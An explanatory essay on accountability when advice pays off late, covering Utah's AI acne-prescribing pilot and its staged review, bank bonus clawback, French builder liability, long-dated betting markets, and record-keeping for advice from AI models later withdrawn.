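### Utah's acne pilot

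Utah is testing a form of staged release. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which the company Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe acne treatments to adults without an office visit. Oversight loosens as the number of patients grows:

1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and doctors review its decisions daily.
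3. After that, doctors review a sample of the prescriptions each week.

Mistakes in the pilot are relatively easy to reverse. The AI can choose only from an approved list of creams and other topical treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne. A patient can usually stop using a cream that irritates the skin. But a mistaken diagnosis could do more harm if it delayed treatment for another condition.

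A patient count can include people whose outcomes nobody has seen yet. The number of known outcomes at each point depends on how quickly patients join. Suppose it takes 60 days to judge whether a treatment has worked, patients join at a steady rate, and the final loosening comes at the 500th patient.

| New patients per day | Day of the 100th patient | Outcomes known by then | Day of the 500th patient | Outcomes known by then |
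|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 250 | 380 |

At all four rates, the AI starts prescribing by itself before a single 60-day outcome is known. The more popular the app is, the less evidence there is when oversight loosens. Requiring recorded outcomes for 100 and then 500 patients before loosening oversight would fix this, and the company could still stop earlier if patients complain of irritation.

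The doctors can immediately check whether they agree with the AI. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. Agreement is an early indicator, but probably a fairly good one here, because doctors already know from earlier patients how the approved treatments work. The pilot has to test whether the AI chooses the right patients for an acne cream, not whether the cream works. But a doctor who reviews the same photographs and answers as the AI may miss the same things.

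An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, also reduces oversight after a set number of cases. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10%. If 2% of renewals were wrong and the AI issued 350 in a week, a sample of 35 would have only a 51% chance of including a mistake. But the patient has already taken the drug, so a renewal starts with evidence that a first prescription lacks.

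Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, which the Utah Department of Commerce answered in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous in designs of this kind. Continuous review would catch more prescribing errors, but it would not make the outcomes arrive sooner. A newsletter from the law firm Hooper Lundy describes a comparison of the AI's outputs with clinicians' decisions, where the reported incidents posed at most a minor-to-moderate risk to patients. This comparison also measures agreement with clinicians rather than what later happened to the patients.

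The state's contract with Nolla Health, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), provides some of what is needed for a log and a stopping rule. It requires the company to have an effective plan to monitor and minimise risks. The company must remove patients' identities before giving outside auditors data on individual patients. The auditors can then count bad outcomes, but a recall would depend on the company, which knows who the patients are.

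State law, as given in FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements*, allows immediate removal of a participant that breaks the law or its agreement. But a company could follow every rule while its patients did badly. A stopping rule based on patient outcomes would need its own threshold, such as a maximum share of patients whose skin is worse after 60 days.

The pilot is due to end on 5 October 2027. If five patients joined each day and their results took 60 days, about 300 would still have unknown outcomes on that date. The state could stop new prescriptions in early August and use the last two months to follow up patients already in treatment, or let the pilot run to the end and wait until December to decide whether to extend it.

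## Holding advisers accountable when outcomes come late

The officials who approved Utah's acne pilot will probably still be in their jobs when its last patients get their results. But an engineer who recommends a flood wall in 2026 may have retired long before a serious storm tests it. By then the engineer's firm will have collected its fee, and if the wall fails, the cause may be something other than the engineer's advice, such as poor maintenance.

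People also misremember what they predicted. In a 1975 study by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, people estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow. When asked months later to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. So the engineer and the city can't rely on their memory of a prediction made twenty years earlier.

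### Voters who reward relief but not preparedness

Elections hold governments to account every few years, but the benefits of preparing for disasters can take decades to appear. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied how this affects American presidents, using data from more than 3,000 counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they added up federal spending on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control, in the three years before each election. They estimated how each kind of spending affected the vote for the president's party, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

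Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the president's party's share of the vote there by about 0.77 percentage points. Healy and Malhotra separately estimated that a 1% rise in relief nationwide, about $122 million over four years, would gain the party about 4,500 votes, or one for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

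Yet preparedness appeared to be an excellent investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated its return as follows:

1. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million.
2. It reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%.
3. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent.
4. Counting later cycles too, with a 4% interest rate and projects that lose 6% of their value each year, the saving was about $15 per dollar.

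The 95% range for the second step is wide, corresponding to a saving of about $1.60 to $13 per dollar in one cycle. The estimated saving is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra note that the next project might return less if the government has already chosen the most urgent ones.

Delay may not be the main reason voters ignored preparedness. Voters did not reward projects that began and ended within a single presidential term either, so difficulty knowing which president to thank probably doesn't explain the result. This test does not rule out delay completely, because a flood wall finished within a term may not face a flood for years. The type of spending mattered more, since voters rewarded relief only when it was paid directly to individuals and gave no detectable reward for collective relief such as clearing debris.

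*The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, a later study by Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), challenges the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention before relief and 20% would do the reverse. Respondents also favoured hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention. In real votes, ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures.

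Both studies could be right, because the survey told people what each governor had spent, while real voters may never hear about a flood that a wall prevented. Gilens and colleagues suggest that a lack of information could explain why voters don't reward spending on preparedness. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research in which state legislators typically thought the public cared more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. If voters' lack of information is the obstacle, governments could win some credit by publicising preparedness when they pay for it, without waiting for a flood.

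### Dated forecasts with written rules

The easiest remedy is a written record. It should contain the date, the forecast as a probability, and a rule for how and when to settle it. For example, an engineer could record in December 2026 a 20% chance that floodwater will enter more than 500 homes in the district by the end of 2045, as counted by the national flood agency. Open Philanthropy learned little from its attempt to score old forecasts because they often lacked this detail.

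The record should also state the forecast's assumptions. If the engineer assumed that the city would spend £2 million a year on maintenance and the city spent nothing, a later reader can take that into account when judging the forecast. Recording the assumption in advance also stops the engineer from inventing it after the wall fails.

The law requires Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's official economic forecasts, to assess the accuracy of its earlier forecasts at least once a year, and the office publishes the results. The individual forecasters may have left by then, but their successors have to explain the errors. This holds the institution accountable by putting its reputation at risk, although forecasters who have left face no penalty.

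### Bankers' bonuses

An employer can make late results matter to its staff by delaying part of their pay. British banks must hold back part of the bonuses of "material risk takers", employees whose decisions can seriously affect the bank. If a problem appears, the bank can cancel the unpaid part (malus) and demand the return of money it has already paid (clawback).

In 2015, regulators extended the deferral period for senior managers' bonuses to as much as seven years (CMS Law-Now, 2015). They shortened it to four in October 2025. The table compares the minimum requirements for a senior manager who receives a £1 million bonus.

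| | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral period | 7 years | 4 years |
| Earliest payment of a deferred instalment | After 3 years | After 1 year |
| Amount deferred | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| Amount still unpaid just before the third anniversary | £600,000 | £234,000 |

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the banks, made the change jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to the PRA's *Remuneration Reform* (2025), the regulators wanted to bring British rules closer to those of other countries, help British banks compete for staff, and simplify the system. The PRA also found that 70% of the bad outcomes of risks taken by people in banks came to light within four years, but less than half within three.

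These figures support a four-year period over a three-year one, but 30% of the bad outcomes came to light after four years. The true share may be higher, because the PRA could count only the outcomes that someone had already discovered. The data on withdrawn medicines have the same weakness. Paying in yearly instalments weakens the incentive further. Just before the third anniversary, more than half of the problems are still hidden, but the bank may already have paid half of the deferred money.

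Clawback covers some of the later cases. Under the rules in PRA (2025), a bonus can be clawed back for at least seven years after it is awarded, and a bank can extend this to at least ten for a senior manager if an investigation has begun. But recovering money is harder than withholding it, especially when the person has left the bank and spent it. The PRA therefore expects banks to keep records of bonuses paid to former employees and to freeze unpaid bonuses during an investigation. A bank may also cut a bonus from a different year than the failure, which helps when the bonus for the year of the failure can no longer be recovered.

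### Ten years of liability for builders

French builders are liable for serious defects for ten years after the client accepts the work. The insurer SMABTP (2022) explains that the Spinetta law requires builders to carry insurance for damage above a certain severity and presumes them responsible for it, so the owner does not have to prove who was careless years earlier. *Article 1792-4-1 of the French Civil Code* (translated in French Business Law) ends this liability after ten years. According to Thioye (2004), courts have allowed later claims in a few cases, when the owner could prove fraud or a fault outside the contract.

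In the United States, most states have a statute of repose for construction, which bars claims a fixed time after the work is finished, even if nobody could have found the defect by then. The limit is generally four years in Tennessee and, for hidden defects, ten in California, which is about the same as in France. French law is stricter on builders during those ten years, because American owners usually have to prove negligence or a breach of contract, and witnesses and documents may have disappeared by the time they sue.

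Neither system would have helped the British schools with aerated concrete roofs. The oldest planks took about 30 years to show serious damage, so a ten-year liability would have ended about 20 years before that.

Compulsory insurance makes it more likely that someone will pay for the repair, but it can also protect the builder from the consequences. In France the owner's insurer pays first and can then seek the money from the builder's insurer. *Rapport sur l'assurance construction* (Dumas, Bryas et al., 2006), a report by government inspectors, found that owners' insurers used this right only partially, under an agreement meant to reduce costs. As a result, the damage often stayed off the builder's claims record and did not raise the builder's premiums. The builder could even be paid to do the repair. The inspectors recommended requiring owners to ask the builder to fix a defect before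 turning to the insurer.

The insurer may also fail before the ten years are up. In *Crise du secteur de l'assurance-construction*, the deputy Falorni told the French government that the collapse of companies such as Gable, Elite and CBL had left several thousand building sites without cover. In *Libre prestation de service*, a 2022 reply to another deputy, Causse, the government blamed such failures on aggressive selling, with prices well below the market and too little care in choosing risks. Feedback delay makes this strategy tempting, because premiums arrive at once and claims can take years. The government extended a guarantee fund to cover private owners whose insurers had failed.

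### Why bets on distant events give poor prices

A bet makes people pay if they are wrong, and no one has to prove they were at fault. Buffett's ten-year bet worked this way. Prediction markets are harder to run over such a long period because they need many traders, and few people want to lock up money for a decade.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a city does not flood by 2036, and a trader is 98% sure that it won't. If the trader could earn 4% a year in a savings account, an expected payment of $0.98 in ten years is worth only 0.98 ÷ 1.04¹⁰ = $0.66 today, so the trader will not pay more than 66 cents. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if the city does flood, can therefore stay as high as 34 cents, although the trader thinks the chance of a flood is 2%. Someone who reads that price as a probability would greatly overestimate the risk.

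Paying interest on the stakes reduces this problem. The prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket have paid interest on some open positions. If the rate matched the savings account's 4%, the trader would pay up to 98 cents. But a trader who expects to earn 8% a year from shares would still pay only up to about 67 cents, so investing the stakes in a share index may be better.

Buffett and Protégé Partners also invested their stakes. According to Buffett's 2017 letter to shareholders, they first bought US government bonds at about 64 cents for each dollar payable after ten years. They later exchanged the bonds for shares in Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, and the charity Buffett had chosen received about $2.2 million.

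Another proposal is to let people bet on what the market price will be in a year. Traders get their money back sooner, but they are predicting one another's opinions instead of the flood. A mistake that everyone shares can go uncorrected for years, as in reciprocal scoring.

### Advice from a model that no longer exists

AI advisers can disappear much faster than engineers. In November 2026 Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. At that rate, Google would release about 15 more before the results of advice with a 180-day delay arrived. New releases don't always replace old ones, but a person who asks in 2036 why a chatbot recommended a particular pension in 2026 will almost certainly be talking to a different model. The new model may give a convincing explanation without access to what the old one computed.

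Companies therefore have to save the evidence when they give the advice.

| What to keep | What it shows later |
|---|---|
| The model version, its standing instructions and its tools | Which other people received advice from the same system |
| The user's question and the documents the model read | Whether the advice was reasonable given what was known |
| The full advice, its date, any probabilities and the rule for settling them | Whether the advice was right |
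| What the user did next | Whether the advice could have caused the outcome |
| The companies that built and supplied the system | Who can still answer for it |

Scoring the advice requires only its text and the outcome, but someone has to collect the outcomes, as drug companies have to run confirmatory trials after an accelerated approval. Finding out why the model gave the advice may require running the old model again, so the developer has to keep the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

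A fine has no effect on a model that its developer has withdrawn, so a person or company has to be accountable for the model's advice. This could be the developer, the business that offered the service, or a professional who passed the advice on. Their contracts can specify in advance who pays, and who keeps the records if one of them closes.

Current laws require some of these records, but often for much less time than the outcomes take.

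| Rule | What it covers | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Automatic logs of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants | 6 months |
| EU AI Act | Technical documents about the design of high-risk systems | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| California employment rules | Data from automated systems that help make decisions about workers | 4 years |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission rules | Registered investment advisers' written recommendations | 5 years |

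Under the EU rules, a company could have a system's design documents after ten years but no record of the advice it gave a particular person. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. For uses such as hiring, they would begin no later than December 2027. The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to log AI advice. Keeping more data for longer creates a privacy risk, which companies can reduce by storing people's names separately from the advice.

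A new EU directive on product liability treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The right to claim generally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help someone whose only loss was money, because of bad pension advice. In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law, and courts are still deciding whether a chatbot's words count as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, but this early ruling did not decide whether the company was liable.

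### The case against late penalties

Punishing advisers for bad outcomes means punishing some who were careful but unlucky. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 advisers are careful and 5% of their recommendations fail, while the other 100 are careless and 15% of theirs fail. If each adviser makes one recommendation, 45 from careful advisers and 15 from careless ones will fail. A rule that punishes every failure would therefore punish three careful advisers for every careless one.

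A good record allows a fairer test, because an investigator can check whether the advice was reasonable when the adviser gave it. The British clawback rules take this approach. A bank has to seek repayment only if there is evidence of misbehaviour or material error, or a serious failure of risk management. The rules for unpaid bonuses are harsher, because a bank should also reduce them when its financial performance falls sharply, which may be nobody's fault.

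Large penalties can also discourage useful advice. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of saving a city £10 million and a 10% chance of costing it £5 million. The city would gain £8.5 million on average. But if the adviser earns a £50,000 fee and must pay £1 million when the project fails, the expected penalty is £100,000, twice the fee. The adviser will do better to recommend against the project or refuse the work. The city could avoid this by limiting the penalty to the fee, or by paying a bonus if the project succeeds.

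A distant penalty may also be too weak to deter anyone. To someone who discounts the future at 8% a year, a fine of £100,000 in ten years feels like £46,000 today, and less if they expect to have retired abroad by then. A larger fine would restore the deterrent but hurt unlucky advisers more.

A penalty has no effect if the company that should pay it has closed. A small AI company could sell pension advice for three years, pay its profits to shareholders and shut down decades before its customers retire. Regulators could require such a company to buy insurance or place money with an independent trustee before it starts. Either requirement would raise the price of the advice, and the French failures show that the insurer needs supervision too.
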